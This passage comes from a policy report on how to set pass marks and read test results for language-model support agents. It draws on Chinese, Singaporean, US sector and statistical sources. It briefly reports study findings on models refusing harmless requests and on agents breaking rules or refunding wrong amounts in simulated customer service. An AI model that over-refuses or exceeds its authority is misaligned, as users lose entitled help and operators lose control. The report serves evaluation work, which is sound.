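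China's national standard sets the size of the test but does not supply the questions. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It applies to services that generate content for the public, mainly those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 safety risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

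An appendix of reference methods calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever builds the bank can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover. The builder must also update the bank every month and write down how to recognise each risk.

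Singapore's approach starts from the application. In the pilot described earlier, 16 firms tested 17 applications from 10 industries, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking or using the output. According to the foundation, the ground rules required each application to be live or intended to go live, and each tester to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

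The pilot produced four recommendations, all of which apply to the support agent. The first is to take time to decide which risks matter before testing. The foundation also found that no organisation had the right test data ready, so the bank should expect to write its own cases, including hostile and unusual ones. It considers checks on intermediate steps necessary for agents. Finally, it recommends using language models as graders, because people cannot read everything, but only after careful design and comparison with human judgements. These recommendations come from practitioners' experience, not from a controlled comparison of testing methods.

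Tailoring depends heavily on the tester's skill. In material for the sandbox that followed the pilot, AI Verify Foundation asks testing firms to show that they can design tests and distinguish a test of the model from a test of the application. MLCommons needs to get its questions right once, whereas under Singapore's approach each tester has to get them right for every client.

### Where each design draws the line

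MLCommons grades most systems by comparing them with others. It takes the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) and that the public can largely obtain and run. It uses the worse of their two scores as the reference, then divides a system's failure rate by the reference rate to set the grade. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit. If, for illustration, the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, the grades are as follows.

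| Grade | Rule | Failures in 12,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A relative grade shows a buyer what the technology can currently achieve, and it encourages developers to improve. But the grade can change even if the agent stays the same. In this example, an agent with 250 failures is "Good", but it would drop to "Fair" if the reference improved to 1 per cent. A contract that requires a "Good" agent should therefore name the version of the benchmark and the date of the grade. These details will matter more if grades appear in sales material, as they would under the risk label planned in MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026).

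The grades are also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the automatic grader to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so it wrongly marks many harmless ones as failures. Much of this error cancels out because the same bias affects the reference system, but a result's error band can still cover several grades.

GB/T 45654 uses fixed pass rates instead. The main text requires at least 90 per cent of the model's replies to be free of all 31 risks. Under the reference method, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check, and the model must reach 90 per cent in both. They also draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and 300 from a bank that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Like the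 two pass marks for each buyer of the support agent, these paired limits prevent a model from passing by refusing everything.

The 90 per cent figure is much less useful to the bank. If privacy accounts for 20 of 2,000 questions, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 10 of them, and a model could fail them all and lose only one percentage point. The rate also applies to the model's output before any filtering, so it doesn't cover the vendor's safeguards or tools. For medical and financial services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China ask for protective measures that suit the risk and the setting, but the main text gives no separate pass rate for those services. Somebody else still has to write the sector profile, even with this relatively uniform standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard,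 also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

In Singapore, each organisation sets its own thresholds, and IMDA suggests several ways to do it. Some failures should have a limit of zero in the test, such as content that promotes terrorism or replies that mishandle self-harm. IMDA calls these limits hard gates, but concedes that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases. Where no absolute limit is obvious, the organisation can compare the application with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. The resulting threshold can be lenient. If the retailer's staff often pay refunds to the wrong card, an agent could pass while making the same mistake just as often.

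Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines these approaches. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent, which agencies can adjust. By default, an application could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass, but one piece of seriously harmful advice would require investigation whatever the score. The default reflects a judgement that most users are harmless and that no application resists every clever attack. That judgement may be sensible for a museum's chatbot, but it does not explain why the pass mark should be 95 per cent rather than 99.

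### Working out a pass mark from the consequences

A buyer can instead begin with the harm that a failure would cause. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a month, *C* the average cost of one failure and *L* the loss the buyer will tolerate in that month. The highest acceptable failure rate is then:

*p* = *L* ÷ (*N* × *C*)

Suppose the vendor also sells its agent to a retail chain and a hospital group in the United States. Each handles 1 million conversations a month and will tolerate an average monthly loss of $20,000. A wrong refund costs the retailer $40, so it can accept 500 a month, or 0.05 per cent of conversations. A medical error costs the hospital group $200,000, so it can accept an average of 0.1 a month, or 1 in 10 million conversations. The two limits differ by a factor of 5,000, even though the agent and the tolerated loss are the same.

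These rates are percentages of all conversations, but a tester usually selects the ones that matter, so anyone who sets a pass mark should always state which conversations it is a percentage of. If 5 per cent of the retailer's conversations involve a refund, the 500 permitted failures fall among 50,000 conversations, so the limit for a test made up entirely of refund requests is 1 per cent. A tester who applied 0.05 per cent to that test would be twenty times stricter than the retailer needs.

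A tester could not confirm the hospital group's limit with a few hundred simulated conversations. The group can relax the limit on the agent's errors by having a nurse review its replies. If the nurse catches 99 of every 100 errors, the agent can make ten errors a month, or 1 in 100,000 conversations, and on average only 0.1 a month will reach a patient. This assumes that the nurse catches every kind of error equally well, but a good model's errors may be more plausible and so harder for a tired nurse to notice.

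The formula depends heavily on whose losses count. A refund paid by mistake costs the retailer $40. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses $40 and the retailer saves it, so a calculation based on the retailer's losses would set no limit on wrongful refusals. A patient bears most of the harm from a medical error, whatever compensation the hospital pays. The people who could be harmed, or a regulator acting for them, therefore need some say in setting *C* and *L*.

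Money is also a poor measure of some wrongs. Showing a woman's bank balance to her former husband may cause her no financial loss, but she was entitled to keep it private. Setting aside enough money to cover 500 such disclosures does not make them acceptable. An average can also hide who is harmed. The same 500 wrong decisions would be a different problem if they all affected customers who write in poor English.

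The timing of failures matters too. An average of 0.1 medical errors a month could mean one isolated error every ten months, but a faulty update could cause a hundred in one night. Dishonest customers can also raise the failure rate. If someone posts a trick for getting a $40 refund, thousands of others may try it.

The calculation is still worth doing because the buyer has to explain why it chose one number over another. The result works best as an upper limit on ordinary errors. Privacy breaches, unlawful discrimination and severe injuries need separate limits.

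### One threshold or many

Supporters of uniform thresholds want buyers to be able to compare products. If two vendors both passed at 99 per cent, the bank would not have to find out what each meant by a pass. Ghosh and colleagues designed their overall grade for non-technical people who need a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether to buy a system. A uniform threshold also makes it harder for vendors to shop for a lenient test. Without one, a vendor whose agent fails in 3 per cent of cases could leave a tester that allows 2 per cent for one that allows 5.

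But a common number makes results comparable only if the questions are comparable too. Two companies in China could each build a bank of 2,000 questions, put the 870 discretionary ones in different categories and both report 92 per cent. A company that wanted an easy pass could choose the categories in which its model does best. Letter grades have the same problem. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how its software turns a test score into a rating from A to E, but the user chooses how many prompts to run, so one A could come from far fewer prompts than another.

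The case for tailored thresholds is that a single number would be wrong for almost everyone. A limit of 1 in 10 million would keep a useful refund agent off the market, and a limit of 0.05 per cent would permit 500 medical errors a month at the hospital group. AI Verify Foundation similarly compares a health-care application, where very few invented facts may be tolerable, with a help desk for a company's own staff.

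The weakness of tailoring is that the organisation choosing the threshold often wants the product to pass. IMDA tells organisations to set thresholds before testing so that they cannot change them to suit the results, but it lets them lower a threshold afterwards if they can justify it, for instance because they have added a later safeguard. That is fair when a nurse now reviews every reply, but a vendor under pressure to launch can usually find some justification. A vendor might also call the hospital's agent a "booking assistant" to avoid the health-care profile. The profile should therefore apply whenever patients use the agent, whatever the vendor calls it.

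One compromise, described in Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, is to choose quality indicators for each use but report all of them on the same five levels. This makes reports easier to read, but level four at a retailer is not equivalent to level four at a hospital, and a careless buyer may assume that it is.

A standard should probably keep the questions and definitions for common hazards the same everywhere, and let each sector profile set minimum thresholds that a vendor cannot lower. Buyers could ask for stricter ones. The tester would record every threshold before the test, note any later change, and publish the number of failures and test cases with the verdict. A hospital with a stricter limit than its neighbour could then apply its own limit to the same report, which it could not do if the report gave only a "pass".

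The minimums would have to limit both missed problems and false alarms. Otherwise, a hospital that demanded fewer missed symptoms could end up with an agent that sends half of all routine bookings to a nurse, and a patient with chest pain would have to wait behind those bookings.

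## How do health care, finance, law and government test language models now?

A US hospital or bank that buys the support agent must mostly decide for itself how often the agent may fail. The available certificates and guidance deal more with how the buyer manages AI than with how a product behaves. Law firms can read independent comparisons of legal products, but no regulator requires such comparisons. Federal agencies mainly ask vendors for documents. A horizontal standard should be easiest to agree on where these requirements overlap.

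### Health care

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit backed by hospitals and technology companies, once planned to have independent laboratories test health-care AI, much as they test kettles. Its leaders proposed a national network of these laboratories in late 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Soon afterwards, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, expected about 30 to open within a year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He also wanted a public registry of report cards, where a hospital could have looked up a product such as a support agent before signing a contract.

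When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas, they were still discussing who the laboratories' main customers would be and how to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. The Biden administration endorsed the plan for the laboratories in September 2024, but it had collapsed by early 2025, DistilINFO reports. Anderson later called the plan a misstep and said CHAI had made a wrong assumption about testing before purchase.

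CHAI kept a smaller version of the plan, dropping the term "quality assurance lab" and certifying "assurance services providers" instead. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, one provider says that a model's owner and an organisation with suitable data could finish the process on its platform in a week. CHAI had certified two laboratories by the time of Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. In that article Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, calls CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. The worry is reasonable, since CHAI approves the testers and has the backing of companies as large as Microsoft. But it concerns who should control the testing, and hospitals still need somebody to do it.

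CHAI now puts more effort into helping hospitals manage AI. In May 2026, it published playbooks of baseline controls in eight areas, including risk assessment, staff training and supplier management (CHAI, 2026). Hospitals can also use them to prepare for a certificate from the Joint Commission, whose accreditation the federal government relies on when it admits hospitals to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

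The Joint Commission (2026) launched that certificate in June. It is voluntary and covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. The commission certifies hospitals and health systems, and states that it does not validate individual AI products. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, became the first holder. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* reports that surveyors asked how it protected patient data. Applicants must monitor quality and take part in voluntary reporting of AI safety events.

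A hospital could therefore earn the certificate while its agent misses urgent symptoms, much as a vendor can hold ISO/IEC 42001 while its agent overpays refunds. The monitoring requirement gives the hospital a better chance of noticing the problem. In August, a second body, URAC, awarded its first health-care AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). URAC uses "accreditation" to mean approval of a company's AI governance, which differs from the ISO/IEC meaning.

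The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some products directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for administrative tasks such as scheduling appointments is not a medical device. Software that advises health professionals can also be exempt if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. This second exemption does not cover advice to patients. The hospital's agent is therefore outside the rules while it books appointments, but it might become a medical device if its vendor let it tell patients whether chest pain could wait. Device manufacturers are accountable to the FDA, but hospitals have to assess all other software themselves.

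### Banking

Banks have the most developed testing method of the four fields, but their regulators have excluded language models from it. From 2011, US banks tested their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. They also withdrew older instructions, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

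The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

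The method is useful to anyone writing a standard. Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Before the bank uses it, reviewers examine its design, data and assumptions to check what the Federal Reserve calls conceptual soundness. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 320 do instead of 200, the bank has to consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change.

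Reviewers who validate a bank's model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. The agencies call this work "effective challenge". They judge a validation by its rigour rather than by the reviewers' place in the organisation, and they do not require an outside firm. A bank's "independent validation" of its own model may therefore count as first-party work in ISO/IEC terms.

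Outcomes analysis is harder for the support agent. A bank can count how many borrowers repay, but a customer who receives a wrong explanation of a charge may never find out, so the bank has no later event to count. Somebody has to read a sample of replies and decide which were wrong. The vendor may also keep its code, data and methods secret, which leaves the bank less to inspect. For ordinary models, the agencies say a bank should still learn how a vendor's product works and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for its purpose.

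The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. It has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC asks examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

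Examiners may place each use in one of four tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), they consider seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its output, and where the system came from. The same agent could move up a tier without any change to its model if the bank let it send payments as well as explain charges, because its mistakes would cost more and be harder to undo.

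Examiners may look to adversarial testing, grading by language models, independent challenge and audits for evidence that the controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Steptoe notes the OCC's concern that validating a system once may not be enough when a vendor can change the model or prompt. The OCC also wants human review to be more than a formality. A clerk who must review 600 replies an hour has six seconds for each and will probably approve almost all of them.

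A bank stays accountable for work it outsources. Greenberg Traurig points out that this extends to the developer behind the vendor, with which the bank may have no contract. A wrong statement about a fee can also break consumer law, whether a person or a model wrote it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* therefore suggests contract terms on changes to the AI, notice of incidents, audit rights and liability for errors. These terms matter more to the bank than a certificate that does not mention them.

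The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Departing from it does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal demand for correction, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). But banks will find it hard to ignore their examiners' questions. By June, AI came up in every bank examination, according to a source quoted by Reuters in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, regulators were asking what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

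*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September. A vendor that sells the same agent to national and state banks may have to supply material for two similar but separate reviews.

### Legal services

Law has the clearest published comparisons between products and people. Vals AI, a testing company, released its first Legal AI Report in February 2025. The report compared four products (CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver) with a group of lawyers on seven tasks: extracting data from documents, answering questions about them, summarising them, marking up contracts, analysing transcripts, compiling chronologies and researching company filings. Law firms helped supply the material.

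Harvey scored 94.8 per cent on questions about documents, well above the lawyers. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7 per cent to Harvey's 65. A firm that mostly negotiates contracts would therefore need to check the scores for that task separately. Vals tested legal research in a second report in October 2025, in which the lawyers scored 69 per cent overall and the AI products between 74 and 78. One of those products was ordinary ChatGPT, which scored close to the specialised tools.

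A human baseline helps buyers interpret a score, because 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how lawyers do on the same questions. The baseline itself depends on which lawyers took part, how long they had and what they could look up. The vendors in the first report chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication, so the published scores probably overstate how well products on the market perform. Developers have since replaced the models behind these products, so the reports are now more useful as examples of method than as a buying guide.

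Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and no court accepts a Vals score as a defence. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output as thoroughly as the task requires. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Law firms therefore have a strong reason to want tests, even though nobody requires them.

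### Federal purchasing

The US government can set terms as a customer. In July 2025, an executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, issued memorandum M-26-04 on what vendors should supply. The minimum was an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad output, and a card describing the model, system or data. Agencies could ask for more, including evaluation results.

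A vendor could supply all four without an outside test. The two principles, like the retailer's rule about being "reasonable", are also hard to verify, because testers may disagree about whether a summary of a tax debate is neutral.

Agencies that use AI have separate duties. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. An agency that used the support agent only to give office opening hours would have much less to do.

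The order also requires contracts to let the agency charge the vendor for the cost of decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time. A private bank would have to negotiate such a clause itself.

### One method tried on two systems

A single method of assurance would save all these buyers a great deal of work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* and tried it on two very different systems. An assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, including the organisation's leaders, and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about every stage from the original idea to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a table of good practice to rate both the process and its results at each stage,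 on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest meaning that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The first trial looked at a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, where the researchers interviewed four employees. The second looked at a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and included seven interviews. Kim and colleagues also showed the method to six experts: three from financial companies, two from a car maker and one from a non-profit.

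The interviews revealed problems that testing outputs would have missed. Leaders had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show they were active in AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. In one project, the developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and one participant described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

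These trials are encouraging evidence that one set of questions can be useful in two organisations, but they provide little evidence about whether the method makes AI safer. The researchers applied their own method and revised it between the two trials. They did not collect data on how well either system performed, although rating results was half of the design, and they interviewed nobody seeking housing. Both trials were retrospective, and the company had already withdrawn the document tool. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether a good consultant would have found the same faults without the method. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

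One expert thought the method suited general-purpose AI less well, and another found it too high-level. Three suggested that a version for each industry might make companies more willing to take part, though one of the three could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The meanings participants attached to "harm" and "data" also varied by field, so somebody still has to put a shared list of questions into terms that suit a hospital or a bank.

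### What the four fields share

| | Health care | Banking | Legal services | Federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The Joint Commission, if a hospital applies; the FDA, for devices | Federal and state examiners | Law firms, as buyers | The purchasing agency, under OMB's instructions |
| What they examine | How the hospital governs and monitors AI | Each use, with its permissions and controls | A product's answers on legal tasks | The vendor's documents, and the agency's own high-impact uses |
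| Evidence | Policies, safeguards, monitoring, staff training | Test results, records of decisions, independent challenge, audits | Scores beside those of lawyers | Model cards, use policies, user guidance, sometimes evaluations |
| Who answers for a failure | The hospital for its use of AI; the manufacturer for a device | The bank | The lawyer | The agency for its use; the vendor under its contract |

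Vendor disclosure is the strongest candidate for a common rule. Bank examiners want to know what a vendor's AI does and when it changes, and OMB asks for a card describing the model or system. CHAI has its own card for health-care products, and says 36 health systems and AI companies had agreed to support it by June 2025. One standard file could serve all three if it included the version, permitted uses, known limits, test results and the vendor's promise to announce changes. A law firm could use the same file when choosing a research tool.

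Health care, banking and high-impact government uses include monitoring after launch, and all four fields give people some duty to oversee the system or check its output. A standard could require a named person, a schedule and a record of what that person did about each problem. What the person looks for would be harder to standardise, because the hospital's nurse looks for missed symptoms, the bank's reviewer for a wrong balance or an unauthorised action, and the lawyer for a case that does not exist.

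The fields differ most in how they measure behaviour. Only the legal comparisons routinely test people and products on the same tasks. Federal contracts require political neutrality, while bank examiners care more about whether someone can stop an agent that exceeds its authority. Neither the Joint Commission's certificate nor the OCC's framework sets a maximum failure rate that the support agent's vendor could test against. Common procedures and reports, the first of the four layers of requirements, therefore already have support in several industries, but the thresholds in a sector profile would have to be written almost from scratch.

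Some of this agreement may be shallow. A hospital and a bank can both easily accept "monitor the system" because it commits neither to a particular test. Regulators may also ask for policies and records because those are easier to inspect than behaviour. Industries would quickly agree on a horizontal standard built only from the common requirements, but the hospital would still not know how many urgent symptoms its agent misses.

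## How much can a set of test results prove?

To estimate how often the hospital's agent misses an urgent symptom, a tester tries it on a sample of messages. No sample can show that the agent never makes a mistake. If 5,000 tests reveal no failure, the agent may still fail in up to 0.06 per cent of conversations, or 600 in every million. That limit assumes that the test cases resemble real conversations and that the grader makes no errors.

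### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of all conversations, and the tester picks *n* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is called the 95 per cent upper limit, and it solves:

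(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 5,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. A buyer that already has a limit can divide 3 by that limit to find how many clean tests it needs.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
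| 1 per cent (the US retailer's limit for refund requests) | About 300 |
| 0.05 per cent (the same limit as a share of all conversations) | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the hospital group's limit if a nurse catches 99 per cent of errors) | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (the hospital group's limit without a nurse) | About 30 million |

The first two rows describe the same retailer. A random draw of 6,000 conversations would include about 300 refund requests, and the other 5,700 would be very unlikely to reveal a wrong refund. Testing only refund requests therefore avoids most of the testing.

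The 95 per cent is the chance that a run of 5,000 conversations will include at least one failure if the agent's failure rate is 0.06 per cent, not the probability that a particular agent is safe. If 20 vendors each tested an agent with that failure rate, one of them on average would get a clean run. A single vendor that repeated the test 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean run that it could advertise. A standard should therefore require testers to report every run.

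Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails in 0.01 per cent of conversations, a fifth of the rate the retailer allows, has only a 55 per cent chance of passing 6,000 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure would raise that chance to 75 per cent, but the tester would need about 9,500 tests to support the same limit. The tester has to choose the rule before starting, because adding tests until the result looks good will pass too many bad agents.

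Small samples also make it hard to compare models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a claim that OpenAI's o1 model was better than its rivals at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On a public set of 250 prompts that tests for needless refusals, o1 got about 232 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, judging by the published chart. That lead of 4 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 5. The researchers still consider the claim sound, but only because its supporters also had results from larger private test sets.

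In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change a buyer's mind. Suppose the bank thinks an agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one public set of harmful requests, cuts the probability of the worse rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same run cuts it only to about 44 per cent, so the test is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

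### When one failure could be fatal

The hospital group would need 30 million tests without a failure to confirm its limit of 1 failure in 10 million. A nurse grading one reply a minute would take about 250 working years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. Kaur calculates how well a very large test, with 100,000 prompts, could distinguish a given failure rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test with no failures would reduce its odds relative to the lower rate by less than half. The hospital group's limit is about 140 times lower than that threshold.

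The group therefore needs some protection besides the agent's accuracy. If a nurse reviews the agent's replies and catches at least 99 per cent of its errors, the agent needs to pass only 300,000 tests without an error, which software could run. But the group must also test the nurse. To show that she catches that share, it has to plant about 300 errors if she misses none, and more if she misses any.

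Another option is to take some decisions away from the model. The vendor could add a simple program that sends every message containing a listed symptom straight to a nurse. A tester can inspect that program line by line, and the model would handle only the remaining messages. In either case, the certificate should show the limit that the tests support, even if it is far above the one the hospital wanted.

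### When 5,000 tests are worth fewer

The formula assumes that the tester draws cases from the conversations the agent will actually have. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's customers mix two languages in their messages, the test includes none of them, and the agent gives 5 per cent of them a wrong answer. The agent can pass all 5,000 tests and still make 1,000 errors in a million conversations, well above the formula's limit of 600. The tester could reduce this risk by drawing cases from the bank's past enquiries, although customers may ask a new agent different things. Customers who search for weaknesses are a separate problem, because they do not choose their messages at random.

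Few public test sets come close to a random sample. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 17.1 per cent used random sampling for any part of their method. (Their paper shares the title *Measuring What Matters* with the framework for testing whole applications cited earlier.) They give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam does not predict how it will cope with larger numbers.

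Cases also need to be independent of one another. A tester who needs 5,000 cases might write 50 scenarios and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles one version of a complaint about a late parcel, it will probably handle most of the others, so the extra versions add little information.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect with a small model and maths problems built from templates. When each test used 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by about 2.7 percentage points between tests (its standard deviation). When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't adjust for this change, so margins that should have contained the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 51 per cent of the time.

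Survey statisticians correct for similar cases with a quantity called the design effect. If the cases come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then:

effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates, so 100 problems in groups of ten are worth about 13 independent ones. For coding tasks taken from the same software project, ρ was only 0.037. If ρ were 0.74, the tester with 50 scenarios would have the equivalent of about 67 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.06 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. With a ρ of 0.037, the tester would have the equivalent of about 1,070 cases, and the limit would rise to about 0.28 per cent.

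These limits are rough, since the formula describes the spread of an average score rather than the chance of a clean run. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every group has the same result. Qiu recommends estimating it from earlier tests. This worked well when the model had one attempt at each problem, but the corrected margins were still too narrow when it had 16 attempts. A test report should at least give the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of cases.

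### Answers that change from one run to the next

An agent may answer the same message correctly one time and wrongly the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers from a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 runs of each prompt. The two agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, so a tester who ran each prompt once would have misjudged about 1 in 13.

Repeating each case reduces this kind of error, but it is a poor substitute for writing new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of questions, and averaging over runs reduces only the first. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives values of ρ between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a code benchmark. If those values held for the support agent, running 1,000 cases five times each would give about as much information as 1,040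 to 1,490 independent cases.

Repeating a test question is more useful when many customers will ask it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. In a single standard test, one model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. The retailer's customers may ask "where is my parcel?" 10,000 times a month, so one good answer in testing is little evidence that all of them will get a good answer.

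The right number of repeats depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to find. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough to notice a failure that occurs once in ten answers. But if a prompt fails once in 1,000 answers, a test of 50 answers will miss the failure about 95 per cent of the time.

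Inconsistency matters more when an agent can spend money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, tested them as agents, and ran each task five times. The paper's consistency score for a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that pays a refund correctly in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

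The newest models still had low consistency, but they broke fewer rules than older models. In simulated airline customer service, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Many models, old and new, did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and used a language model to judge the violations.

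Average scores do not show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of the retailer's tasks. One always fails on orders paid for with gift cards, so the vendor can send those to staff. The other fails one time in ten on any order, so nobody knows which refunds to check. A report that gave the results of each run would let the retailer tell the two agents apart.

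### Questions the model has already seen

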